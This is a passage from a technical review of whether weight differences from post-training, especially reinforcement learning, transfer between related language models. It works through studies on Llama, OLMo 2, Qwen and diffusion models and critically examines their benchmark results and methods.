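J(θ) is the matrix of derivatives of a model's logits with respect to its weights. Training changed the source's logits by about J(θ_source)Δ, and adding Δ to the target's weights changes its logits by about J(θ_target)Δ. These changes are similar only if the two models' logits respond similarly to a weight change in the direction of Δ. When they do, adding the weight difference gives roughly the same result as the logit sum with λ = 1.

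Models with the same outputs can respond very differently to the same weight change. For example, a toy model with two weights, a and b, might output a × b. Raising a by 0.1 changes the output from 6 to 6.3 if a = 2 and b = 3, to 6.2 if a = 3 and b = 2, and to 5.7 if a = −2 and b = −3.

Two models have a related property, linear mode connectivity, if every point on the straight line between their weights, (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B for t from 0 to 1, has a loss about as low as at the two ends. Halfway between the toy models (2, 3) and (3, 2), the output is 6.25, close to the 6 at both ends, but halfway between (2, 3) and (−2, −3) it is 0. Linear mode connectivity concerns the loss and not the sensitivities, so it makes a transfer plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

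Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking at the Right Size*, found such low-loss lines between base models and their post-trained versions. They removed about half the layers of the Qwen3-4B base model and repaired the smaller model by distillation. Adding the weight change from distillation to similarly cut-down instruction and thinking versions worked about as well on mathematics as distilling each separately.

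Weight differences can transfer poorly between models that were pretrained separately. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, using two image models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. Adding one model's fine-tuning difference to the other raised the second model's accuracy on satellite images only from 49.4% to 49.6%, while direct fine-tuning reached 98.7%.

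They apply the first-order argument to the target's loss. If g is the gradient of that loss, adding Δ_i to weight i changes the loss by about g_i × Δ_i, which is a decrease only if g_i and Δ_i have opposite signs. Their method deletes every entry of Δ that doesn't meet this condition. The target reached 61.9% when they estimated the gradient's signs from one labelled example per class, and 95.1% when they took the signs from a directly trained target. Δ therefore held a lot of usable information that plain addition failed to use. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) addresses the same mismatch between models of different widths. Both methods have worked with supervised training, but neither study tests a difference from reinforcement learning.

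### Between Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1

Llama 3.1 is Meta's update of Llama 3.0. For each version, Lin and colleagues subtracted the weights of the 8B base model from those of the Instruct model and added the difference to the other version's base model. These differences aren't specific to reinforcement learning. In the table, IFEval is a test of following instructions.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.0 pair | Llama 3.1 with 3.0 difference | Transfer ratio | Llama 3.1 pair | Llama 3.0 with 3.1 difference | Transfer ratio |
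|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 → 81.1 | 56.6 → 79.8 | 91% | 56.6 → 86.5 | 55.6 → 82.8 | 91% |
| MATH | 17.3 → 28.8 | 19.3 → 29.9 | 92% | 19.3 → 50.3 | 17.3 → 44.7 | 88% |
| GPQA | 22.3 → 31.5 | 21.9 → 32.6 | 116% | 21.9 → 31.3 | 22.3 → 25.9 | 38% |
| IFEval | 34.5 → 76.6 | 36.4 → 83.3 | 111% | 36.4 → 80.5 | 34.5 → 76.6 | 95% |

On the two mathematics tests, about 90% of the source pair's gain carries over in both directions. But the recovery rate on MATH is 34% for Llama 3.1 with the older weight difference and 238% for Llama 3.0 with the newer one. This gap mostly reflects how much Meta's post-training improved MATH scores from one version to the next.

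The practical benefit is less clear. The two base models score within two points of each other on all six of the study's benchmarks, so there was little to gain from the newer base. Llama 3.1 with the older weight difference scores 6.7 points higher than Llama 3.0 Instruct on IFEval, but at most 1.1 points higher on four other tests and 1.3 points lower on GSM8K. Llama 3.0 with the newer difference scores below Llama 3.1 Instruct on all six.

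Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, repeated the older-to-newer transfer at 8B and 70B with twelve benchmarks. They report that the merged 70B model achieves about 95% of the performance of Llama 3.1 Instruct, but so does Llama 3.0 Instruct, the older model that supplied the weight difference. The averages, calculated from their scores, are 75.9 for the merged model, 76.2 for Llama 3.0 Instruct and 80.1 for Llama 3.1 Instruct. On MATH, the merged model scored 49.8%, almost the same as Llama 3.0 Instruct's 50.0% and far below Llama 3.1 Instruct's 66.2%. At 8B, the merged model's average was about one point above Llama 3.0 Instruct's.

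Cao and colleagues also predicted each merged model's score by adding the old pair's gain to the new base model's score. Over more than 500 scores for each model size, the prediction explained over 99% of the variation, with a slope of 0.98, which they interpret as a transfer efficiency of 98%. Individual predictions can still be far off, because benchmark scores range from nearly 0 to over 90, and a prediction that gets only the general level of each benchmark right will fit very well. For the 70B model on MATH, the rule gives 16.2 + (50.0 − 27.5) = 38.7, 11 points too low.

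The base scores make some of the gains hard to interpret. In these tests, the Llama 3.1 70B base model scored 1.3% on GSM8K, while the 8B base model scored 50.0%. The larger model is surely not worse at grade-school arithmetic, so it probably failed to give answers in a form the evaluation could read. A weight difference that fixes the answer format would greatly raise the score without improving the model's reasoning.

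### Differences that end in reinforcement learning

Tülu 3 and Tülu 3.1 both start from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and are trained with supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, and finally reinforcement learning, which in Tülu 3.1 uses GRPO. Lin and colleagues subtracted the base model's weights from those of Tülu 3.1 and added the difference to Llama 3.0 8B. GSM8K accuracy rose from 55.6% to 85.8%, compared with 89.9% for Tülu 3.1 itself, a transfer ratio of 91%. MATH accuracy rose from 17.3% to 39.5%, compared with 43.3% for Tülu 3.1.

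They label this difference "GRPO" and conclude that abilities from GRPO transfer between versions. But the difference runs all the way from the base model to the finished one, so it contains every stage of post-training. Their results for intermediate models make it possible to separate the last stage, because

target + (final model − base) = [target + (preference-trained model − base)] + (final model − preference-trained model)

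The left side is the target plus the whole weight difference, and the term in square brackets is the target plus only the difference up to the end of preference training. The gap between their scores is therefore what the weight difference from reinforcement learning adds to a target that already has the earlier stages. The gap doesn't measure what that difference would do for a base model without those stages.

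The table gives GSM8K accuracy after each stage and the last stage's effect on GSM8K and MATH in percentage points. OLMo 2 has its own base model, and Lin and colleagues added its post-training weight differences to earlier checkpoints saved during pretraining.

| Model | Base | Supervised | Preference | Reinforcement learning | Last stage, GSM8K | Last stage, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
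| Tülu 3 | 56.6 | 76.2 | 84.1 | 87.9 | +3.8 | +1.0 |
| Llama 3.0 with Tülu 3 differences | 55.6 | 71.8 | 81.1 | 85.1 | +4.0 | −0.5 |
| OLMo 2 | 67.2 | 71.7 | 82.5 | 85.3 | +2.8 | −1.6 |
| Nearby OLMo 2 checkpoint | 63.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 82.8 | +2.9 | −0.1 |
| OLMo 2 at end of first pretraining stage | 24.4 | 31.7 | 40.4 | 40.2 | −0.2 | +1.0 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for only 12% of Tülu 3's total gain on GSM8K and 15% of OLMo 2's, so the large transfers are mainly evidence about supervised and preference training.

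On GSM8K, the small part of the gain that comes from reinforcement learning transfers fully to Llama 3.0 and to the nearby OLMo 2 checkpoint. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the difference between two of these scores has a standard error of about one point. The gains are probably real, but each transfer ratio could be off by 40 percentage points or more. Measured from Tülu 3's preference-trained model, Tülu 3.1's GRPO stage adds 5.8 points in the model version it was trained on and 4.7 points after the transfer.

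Reinforcement learning added one point to Tülu 3's MATH score and lowered OLMo 2's, so there was almost no gain to transfer on that benchmark. OLMo 2's last stage also added 2.4 points on IFEval, but that gain disappeared on both checkpoints. The good result is therefore specific to one benchmark of easy word problems.

The checkpoint from the end of the first pretraining stage is harder to interpret. It gained 7.3 points from the supervised difference and 8.7 from the preference difference, similar to OLMo 2's own gains of 4.5 and 10.8, but nothing from the reinforcement-learning difference. It may respond too differently from OLMo 2 to weight changes in the directions that reinforcement learning changed.

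The OLMo 2 checkpoint may also be too weak to benefit from reinforcement learning at all, because it comes from just before mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data. *PRISM* (2026) compared mid-training with the reinforcement learning that follows. Mid-training changed more than 90% of the weights, while reinforcement learning changed about 5%, by amounts 370 to 580 times smaller. Reinforcement learning changed the same parts of the network whether or not mid-training had come first, but improved only the models that had been mid-trained. Lin and colleagues didn't run reinforcement learning directly on the OLMo 2 checkpoint, so it's unclear whether the transfer failed or the checkpoint was an unsuitable target.

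### Five checkpoints of one model

To find out when transfer works, Lin and colleagues treated five checkpoints from OLMo 2 7B's pretraining as if they were successive releases. Checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 come from 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps into the first stage, which used general web text. Checkpoints 4 and 5 come from 6,000 and 12,000 steps into the second stage, which used better web text and specialised material. They applied supervised fine-tuning to each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, then added each resulting weight difference to the other four checkpoints.

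The table gives GSM8K accuracy. Each column is a target, and each row is the checkpoint that supplied the difference.

| Source of difference | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Target 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Checkpoint 1 | | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 19.0 | | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | | 68.6 | 70.3 |
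| Checkpoint 4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | | 77.1 |
| Checkpoint 5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | |
| Direct training | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

Checkpoint 5 scored 77.1% with the weight difference from checkpoint 4, slightly higher than the 75.5% it scored with its own training. The gap is about 21 problems and could be chance, though the same transfer also scored higher on MATH500, 34.2% to 33.0%. Transferring the difference from checkpoint 5 to checkpoint 4 recovered 75% of the gain that checkpoint 4 got from direct training.

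Adding a weight difference from a distant checkpoint can greatly lower a model's score. Checkpoint 1's difference cut checkpoint 4's score from 64.5% to 27.5% and checkpoint 5's from 65.5% to 19.6%. The differences from checkpoints 4 and 5 lowered the first three checkpoints' scores by at most 3.4 points. The early checkpoints may have needed larger weight changes to learn the same material, but the study doesn't report the sizes of the differences.

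The number of training steps between two checkpoints is a poor guide to how well a weight difference will transfer between them. Checkpoints 2 and 3 are 329,000 steps apart, yet adding checkpoint 2's difference to checkpoint 3 still raised its score by 15.4 points. Only 6,000 steps separate checkpoints 3 and 4, but adding checkpoint 4's difference to checkpoint 3 lowered its score. Those steps used different data, which seems to have mattered far more than their number.

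Lin and colleagues conclude that stronger models make better use of a transferred difference and that transfer works best between models in a linearly connected region. The experiment can't separate these two effects, because the only two strong checkpoints are also the only close neighbours, and the weak ones are all at least 300,000 steps apart. Strength alone isn't enough, since the strongest targets also had the largest drops in accuracy. Lin and colleagues infer connectivity from the accuracies in the table and don't measure the loss along the lines between checkpoints.

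The result also depends on the kind of training that produced the difference. Adding the mathematics difference from checkpoint 5 left checkpoint 3 at 24.0%, no better than before. Adding OLMo 2's full post-training difference, also taken from the end of pretraining, raised checkpoint 3 to 40.2%. General instruction training may depend less on a close match than narrow mathematics training does.

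Adding checkpoint 1's weight difference to checkpoint 4 more than halved checkpoint 4's GSM8K score but raised its MATH500 score from 11.6% to 19.2%. The GSM8K prompts included eight worked examples, while the MATH500 prompts had none. One possible explanation is that the difference damaged the model's arithmetic but taught it how to present an answer, which would help only when the prompt didn't already demonstrate this.

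### Training on from the merged model

A merged model can also be a starting point for more training. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned all 20 combinations on the same mathematics data. All 20 then beat direct training on GSM8K, by 0.5 to 6.9 points, and 17 beat it on MATH500. The merged models also improved faster during training.

Accuracy immediately after merging did not predict accuracy after further training. Adding checkpoint 1's weight difference to checkpoint 5 reduced its accuracy to 19.6%, but training then raised it to 78.6%. With checkpoint 4's difference, accuracy was 77.1% after merging and 77.2% after training.

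The comparison favours the merged models because their weights reflect two rounds of training on the same examples, one in the source and one in the target, while the directly trained models had only one. Training the target directly for twice as long would show how much of the advantage comes from the extra training. Whatever the cause, a developer who already has the old difference can get this advantage without repeating the first round.

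They also tried carrying the difference forward through all the checkpoints in turn. At each checkpoint, they added the previous difference, trained the result, and subtracted that checkpoint's base weights to get the difference for the next one. Checkpoint 3 reached 67.0% this way, compared with 62.7% when it received only the difference from training checkpoint 2 directly and 60.4% with no transfer. By checkpoint 5, the advantage over the simpler transfer had shrunk to 0.3 points.

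The study doesn't include reinforcement learning that starts from a merged model. This would be useful to test because a better starting model would produce more correct answers to learn from on hard questions.

### Reuse across later releases

A new release may already have the skill that the old weight difference would add. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on three languages and added the resulting weight differences to Llama 3.1 Instruct. On a multilingual knowledge test, scores rose from 27.7% to 43.2% in Turkish and from 27.6% to 32.3% in Malagasy. They fell from 33.0% to 32.3% in Sinhala, where Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0 before the transfer.

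Continued pretraining is a milder kind of update. Cao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 base models further on a document the models had never seen, then added the original post-training difference. Models of both sizes answered 76.7% of questions about the document correctly, while the ordinary Instruct models answered none correctly. The 8B model scored 1.4 points below the Instruct model on GSM8K, but 9.1 points below it on the programming test HumanEval and 11.4 points below it on a test of calling software functions. These larger drops may mean that abilities that depend on exact output are more fragile.

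*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to personal adapters when a phone's language model changes. An adapter is a small set of weight changes added to a frozen model, and these were trained on 19 users' own choices of film tags. The update from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 keeps the architecture, so the old adapters still load. But accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average, 18 of the 19 users got worse results, and 23% of previously correct answers changed. The adapters came from supervised training on a narrow task, but the result shows that a matching architecture doesn't make two releases interchangeable.

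Copying isn't possible for the next generation because Qwen3.5-4B has 32 layers instead of 36, a new type of attention in three quarters of them, and a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens instead of 152,000. Chen and colleagues tried a published method for mapping adapter weights from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini, but it performed poorly. They instead trained a new adapter to match the old personal model's predictions, which kept accuracy at its earlier level in all the updates they tested. Fu and colleagues avoided the same problem by training Qwen3-8B on a policy shift from Qwen2.5 models.

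The most direct test for reasoning would be to add the weight difference from RLVR alone to a newer base model and compare the result with running RLVR on that model. No published study appears to have done this. Lin and colleagues moved all their reinforcement-learning differences backwards, to older models, because there was no version of Tülu built on Llama 3.0. Other studies have moved differences from reinforcement learning alone, but to other kinds of target. *Knowledge is Not Enough* moved one to a model that had learned new facts. *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, 2026) moved one from a language model to a related vision-language model. Adding 5% of the full difference raised a visual mathematics score from 75.0% to 76.1%.

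*Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test. A diffusion language model starts with masked text and fills in the tokens over several steps, in a flexible order. Developers often make one by training an ordinary base model further, so it descends from that model. Qin and colleagues took the weight changes that reinforcement learning on code had made to an ordinary Qwen2.5 model and added them to DiffuCoder, a diffusion model from the same family that already had instruction training.

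| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source before reinforcement learning | 86.0 | 72.2 | 41.8 |
| Source after | 85.4 | 70.6 | 43.3 |
| DiffuCoder | 65.9 | 65.9 | 34.8 |
| DiffuCoder with the difference | 64.6 | 66.9 | 34.6 |
| DiffuCoder trained directly | 63.4 | 66.9 | 40.5 |

Adding the weight difference barely helped DiffuCoder, but reinforcement learning had barely helped the source model on these tests either. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether a useful gain would have transferred.

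Differences from other training did carry over to diffusion models. Adding the instruction-tuning difference of Qwen2.5-7B to Dream, a diffusion descendant, raised Dream's MATH500 score from 20.8% to 40.2%, slightly above the 38.4% of Dream's own instruction-tuned version. Moving a difference from Dream back to the ordinary base model lowered that model's GSM8K score from 62.5% to 56.0%. Qin and colleagues suggest that a descendant keeps much of the structure an older difference relies on, while a difference learned after the conversion may rely on features the ancestor never had. Moving differences from a newer version to an older one worked for Llama, so direction may matter only when the models differ greatly.

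Long reasoning transferred less well. The reasoning version of Qwen3-8B was trained from the base model with supervised training and reinforcement learning. Adding the weight difference between the two to the diffusion model DreamReasoner raised its AIME 2024 score from 5.8% to 21.2%. DreamReasoner's own post-training raised the score to 71.7%, so the transfer recovered 23% of that gain. It recovered 31% on MATH500 and only 9% on AIME 2025.

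## Isolating the reinforcement-learning part of a weight difference

Lin and colleagues could isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because each stage of post-training started from the checkpoint where the previous one ended. Two other studies aimed to transfer only what reinforcement learning had changed, one between language models and the other from a language model to a vision-language model.

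### Subtracting a supervised model

Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with GRPO, and subtracted the weights of the supervised model from those of the GRPO model. They called the difference a reasoning vector and added it to Qwen2.5-Instruct, Alibaba's post-trained version of the model. They hypothesized that both source models learned the same things from the GSM8K data, so the subtraction removes this shared knowledge and leaves only the reasoning that came from reinforcement learning.

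Whether this works depends on where the GRPO run started. Write θ₀ for the base model's weights, and Δ_SFT and Δ_RL for the changes made by the two kinds of training. If both runs started from θ₀, then

vector = (θ₀ + Δ_RL) − (θ₀ + Δ_SFT) = Δ_RL − Δ_SFT

Adding this vector gives the target the reinforcement-learning update and also subtracts a supervised update that the target never had. If the GRPO run continued from the supervised model, the supervised update does cancel:

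vector = (θ₀ + Δ_SFT + Δ_RL) − (θ₀ + Δ_SFT) = Δ_RL

The study's wording supports both readings. The abstract describes the two models as "identically initialized", and the formal definition treats them as counterparts trained on the same data by different methods. But the description of the experiments calls the GRPO model "further trained", and a figure caption describes the vector as the result of the reinforcement-learning phase. Zbeeb and colleagues don't name either source model, so readers can't check the model cards. Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, read the study as using two separate runs from one base model. That reading is more likely because it matches the formal definition.

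When Δ_RL and Δ_SFT are measured from the same starting model, the method isolates reinforcement learning only if Δ_RL contains much of Δ_SFT, and other measurements suggest that it doesn't. Tang and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model on five documents, first with supervised training and then with GRPO. The cosine similarity between the two stages' weight changes was close to zero in almost every layer, so the two changes shared almost nothing that could cancel.

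The two updates can also differ greatly in size. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small adapters for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on mathematics, science, logic and code in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*. The average length of the weight change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) was about 0.03 with GRPO and 7.4 with supervised training. If the updates to the source models in *Reasoning Vectors* differed in size by the same ratio, the sign-reversed supervised update would account for more than 99.99% of the vector's squared length.

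These sizes depend on the learning rate and the number of steps, and a small update can still have a large effect. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the tiny GRPO update for mathematics raised accuracy by 3.6 points, while the much larger supervised update raised it by 2.4. Some of the benefit in *Reasoning Vectors* could therefore come from reinforcement learning even if both models were trained from the same starting point, but the subtraction wouldn't have isolated that contribution.

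### The vector and the prompt

Zbeeb and colleagues tested each target with the vector added at full strength (α = 1), first with an ordinary prompt and then with the instruction "Think step by step". The table gives accuracy in percent. SciQ is a multiple-choice science test, and BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult tasks. They used five of those tasks.

| Benchmark | 1.5B target | With vector | With vector and prompt | 7B target | With vector | With vector and prompt |
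|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| HumanEval | 54.9 | 57.1 | 59.2 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 51.2 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 71.3 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| SciQ | 25.6 | 27.1 | 27.2 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6.7 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.7 |

The abstract's main figure, a gain of 4.9 points on GSM8K at 1.5B, combines 2.6 points from the vector and 2.3 from the prompt. Excluding the 1.5B model's jump on BIG-Bench Hard, the vector adds an average of 1.7 points across the other nine comparisons, and the prompt adds another 1.5.

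Zbeeb and colleagues argue that the prompt activates the ability that the vector transferred. To test this, they would need to give the same prompt to the target model without the vector, but they don't report doing so. The prompt might help that model just as much.

All the scores come from single runs, as Zbeeb and colleagues acknowledge. A gain of 2.6 points on GSM8K is 34 problems out of 1,319, with a standard error of between one and two points, depending on how much overlap there is in the problems the two models solve. The gain of 2.2 points on HumanEval is about four problems out of 164. The HumanEval score of 57.1% also looks wrong, because with one attempt at each problem, 93 correct answers give 56.7% and 94 give 57.3%.

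The jump on BIG-Bench Hard is too large to be chance, but it may have little to do with reasoning. Three of the five tasks are multiple choice, so a model that guessed randomly on those and scored zero on the other two would average about 11%. The unmodified 1.5B model scored only 6.7%, probably because it gave many answers in a format the evaluation couldn't parse. The 7B model, which started well above guessing, gained only 0.9 points from the vector.

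With the prompt, the combination beats the GRPO source model on all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 7.4 points. The untouched targets already beat that source on four of them, which makes the result less impressive. The transfer ratio can't be calculated without a score for the supervised source model, and the recovery rate can't be calculated because nobody trained the Instruct models directly with the same GRPO procedure.

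### Starting scores that are too low

On GSM8K, the unmodified targets score 28 and 36 points below Alibaba's own figures for these Instruct models, which are 73.2% at 1.5B and 91.6% at 7B. The gaps on HumanEval are only 7 and 8 points. Even with the vector and the prompt, both targets score well below Alibaba's GSM8K figures for the unmodified models.

The GRPO source model has the same problem. At 7B it scores 57.3% on GSM8K, the data it was trained on, while Zeng and colleagues' GRPO-trained Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.9% in the RAST experiments.

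The most likely explanation is that the evaluation cut off many correct solutions or failed to extract their final answers. If so, better formatting alone could raise the score, as it may have done for the Llama 3.1 70B base model. Zbeeb and colleagues observe that outputs became more structured and consistently formatted after they added the vector. Counting the answers the evaluation failed to extract, with and without the vector, would show how much of the gain comes from better formatting.

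It is also unclear which model is the baseline. The paper describes it as the official Instruct model when explaining the experiments, but labels the same 45.1% score "SFT baseline" in the table of ablations. A third table lists the baseline at 45.7% and the model with vector and prompt at 49.4% instead of 50.0%, although the paper used greedy decoding on GSM8K, which should give nearly the same score every time. With the figures in the third table, the total gain is 3.7 points instead of 4.9.

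### Scaling, altered problems and subtraction

Zbeeb and colleagues varied the strength α on the 1.5B model to find the best value. GSM8K accuracy was 47.2% at α = 0.5, 50.0% at 1 and 48.1% at 1.5. They take the peak at 1 as a sign that the vector needs no rescaling for transfer. However, the model solved at most 37 more problems at α = 1 than at the other two values, and they don't report accuracy at α = 0 with the same prompt, which would be the most useful comparison.

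They also wrote three altered versions of GSM8K. One has larger numbers and more steps, another adds typing errors and irrelevant digits, and the third shuffles the sentences.

| 1.5B model | Original | Harder | Noise | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 45.7 | 38.2 | 41.0 | 40.6 |
| With vector | 47.7 | 41.9 | 44.3 | 43.2 |
| With vector and prompt | 49.4 | 43.8 | 46.8 | 45.5 |

The vector improves scores slightly more on the altered problems than on the originals, so the model probably isn't reciting memorised solutions. The gains could still come from clearer answer formatting, which would raise scores on all four versions.

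In the last test, they subtracted the vector from the target model instead of adding it. GSM8K accuracy fell to 33.4%, which they report as a drop of 11.8 points, and they conclude that the vector contributes strongly to the model's reasoning. But almost any large enough change to a model's weights will harm it, and they didn't try a random vector of the same size. The prompts also differed, since only the model with the vector subtracted was told to think step by step.

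A random vector should do about as much harm when added as when subtracted, but this one helps when added and harms when subtracted, so its direction evidently matters to the GSM8K score. The same would be true of a vector that affected only the length or layout of answers. If both source models started from the base model, subtracting the vector also means adding the supervised update. The drop might then only mean that fine-tuning on GSM8K's short written solutions is bad for a model that has learned to write longer ones.

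A worked example in the appendix doesn't strengthen the case. In the problem, 240 applicants fail the second stage of a selection, and some of them submit portfolios. The model with the vector takes a ninth of the 360 applicants who failed the first stage, although the printed problem doesn't mention a ninth. Zbeeb and colleagues present the model's final answer as correct.

Transfer between coding and mathematics was weaker. A vector from reinforcement learning on HumanEval raised GSM8K accuracy by 2.1 points. The paper reports a gain of 1.8 points on HumanEval from the mathematics vector, although its main results list 2.2.

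### A source pair trained in sequence

Tang and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by starting reinforcement learning from the supervised model and then subtracting that model's weights from the result. They add the difference to another copy of the base model that has had supervised training on different documents. They want this target model to get the facts from its own documents and the skill of using them from the weight difference.

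The target model had to answer questions from memory about long documents from the LooGLE benchmark. It scored 32.9% after supervised training and 44.6% with the difference added. Direct GRPO on the target's documents reached 46.2% after 100 steps, so adding the difference recovered 88% of the gain from direct GRPO. The direct run was still gaining about two points every 25 steps when it ended, so a longer run would have lowered that percentage. The direct run took 91 minutes per document on eight A100 GPUs.

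The skill also carried over to new kinds of tools. A weight difference learned from film-related software tools raised the average success rate on 20 other categories from 21.9% to 32.2%, and every category improved.

Tang and colleagues attribute the success to the near-zero cosine similarity between the two updates, which they take to mean that facts and skills occupy separate parts of the weights. But their results show that the two can still interfere. When they added the difference before the target's supervised training instead of after it, accuracy was only 36.5%. Fine-tuning the source model on the new documents after reinforcement learning gave 30.3%, lower than supervised training alone.

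These are the clearest gains so far from a weight difference that comes only from reinforcement learning. However, the source and target models are very closely related, and remembering documents or calling tools is a different skill from solving mathematics problems.

### From a language model to a vision-language model

Ji and colleagues attempt a harder transfer, from mathematics in text to mathematics with diagrams. A vision-language model contains an ordinary language model, whose weights its developers trained further so that it could work with images. Call the weights of this part V, and let B and R be a text-only model from the same family before and after reinforcement learning. Then

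R − V = (B − V) + (R − B)

The first term on the right is the difference that existed before reinforcement learning, and the second is what reinforcement learning changed. Many earlier methods merge the finished reasoning model into the target by taking (1 − λ)V + λR. This equals V + λ(B − V) + λ(R − B), so it also moves the target towards B, which was never trained on images.

Ji and colleagues then keep only part of R − B. For each weight matrix, they use singular value decomposition to write the change Δ as a sum of simple parts in order of size:

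Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part detects one pattern v in the matrix's input and adds one pattern u to its output, with strength σ. The method keeps only the first part, the leading direction, and scales it up to the size of the whole change, √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …). If a change had only two parts, with strengths 4 and 3, its size would be 5, so the method would discard the second part and raise the first part's strength from 4 to 5. In the Qwen model, the leading direction typically holds 18% of the squared size, so the scaling factor is about 2.4.

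They did this for the attention and feed-forward matrices and left everything else in the target unchanged, including the parts that process images. The main target is Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, and the source pair is Qwen3-8B-Base before and after 120 steps of training on mathematics with a variant of GRPO. They chose λ = 0.05 using separate validation problems. The benchmarks include the three visual mathematics tests used for ProxyThinker, a fourth called DynaMath, and MMStar, which tests visual understanding more broadly. The averages are calculated from the other scores.

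| What is added to the target | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision | DynaMath | MMStar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 42.0 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 54.8 | 54.9 |
| Earlier difference only | 74.7 | 41.5 | 37.2 | 64.7 | 54.1 | 54.4 |
| Whole RL update | 76.1 | 44.5 | 39.5 | 65.7 | 54.7 | 56.1 |
| Leading direction | 79.2 | 50.2 | 47.0 | 69.1 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Earlier difference and whole update | 76.7 | 45.3 | 40.5 | 66.1 | 55.9 | 56.9 |
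| Earlier difference and leading direction | 81.0 | 52.0 | 49.0 | 70.1 | 59.7 | 62.3 |

Transferring the whole update improves the average score by 1.2 points, compared with 6.0 for its leading direction alone. Adding the earlier difference as well raises these gains to 2.0 and 7.5 points, even though the earlier difference lowers every score when added by itself. This may be because the update was learned at B, and moving the target slightly towards B makes it respond to the update more as B did.

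Merging with the whole update also lowered the target's scores by 0.5 to 1 point on each of four tests, which covered reading text in images, answering university-level questions and recognising objects. Using the leading direction instead avoided nearly all of these losses. However, merging with the whole update also moves the target towards the text-only model, so the losses may not come from reinforcement learning.

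The method helped two older targets less, with average gains of 3.8 points for a LLaVA model built on Llama 3 and 1.5 points for Idefics2, which is built on Mistral. Across all three targets, the leading direction beat the whole update in 12 of 15 comparisons. The best of ten other merging methods tested on the Qwen model was AdaRank, which adapts to the target's test inputs without seeing the answers. It averaged 61.6%, less than a point below the leading-direction method.

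### What the controls explain

Unlike *Reasoning Vectors*, this study includes random controls. Replacing the leading direction with a random one of the same size averaged 74.1% on MathVista over ten draws, and using the smallest direction gave 73.1%. Both are below the unmodified target's 75.0%, so a change of the right size isn't enough to improve the score. Using an earlier checkpoint as B, instead of the true starting point, cut the score from 81.0% to 77.8%.

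Answer format explains little of the leading direction's advantage over the whole update on MathVista. The leading direction solved 83 problems that the whole update missed, and the reverse was true for 40. Only 18 of the 83 involved repetition, a cut-off answer or a failure to extract the answer.

Ji and colleagues conclude that the leading direction transfers better than the rest of the update. As they increased the number of directions from 1 to 16, scaling them to keep the total size fixed, MathVista accuracy fell steadily from 81.0% to 78.3%. But without scaling, the leading direction scored only 75.2%, less than the whole update's 76.7%. The other directions are therefore useful at their original size, and discarding them helps only when the leading direction is scaled up. The best single scaling factor for all the matrices gave 78.5%, so scaling each matrix separately also helps.

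Some of the scores are hard to believe. At λ = 1, the formula replaces all 252 language matrices in the target with those of the text-only base model plus the scaled leading direction. None of these matrices was trained with images, yet the resulting model scored 75.2% on MathVista, slightly above the untouched target. Using the whole update instead of its leading direction gave 61.0%. The target's starting score on MathVerse is also surprisingly low. It scored 42.0%, while the older and slightly smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 46.3% in the ProxyThinker tests. The two studies may have used different selections of problems, but an independent replication would be valuable.

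None of the three measures of survival applies here. The study has no vision-language model trained directly with the same reinforcement learning, and the source pair can't be run on the visual tests.

Ji and colleagues also made source pairs using other kinds of training and transferred each difference in both ways. The table gives MathVista accuracy after each transfer, compared with 75.0% before.

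| Training of the source | Whole update | Leading direction |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 76.7 | 81.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.1 | 78.0 |
| Distillation on fixed answers | 77.6 | 78.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 77.2 | 79.8 |

The reinforcement-learning update helps least of the four when each is transferred whole, though they differ by less than a point. It outperforms the other three only after the selection and scaling, which improve them too.

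## Is the change made by reinforcement learning simple?

Because a small model's difference can improve a much larger model, some researchers infer that reinforcement learning must change something simple. "Simple" can mean at least four things here:

- The change affects only a few of the tokens in an answer.
- Training a few parameters is enough to produce it.
- It points the same way in different models.
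- It only brings out what the base model could already do.

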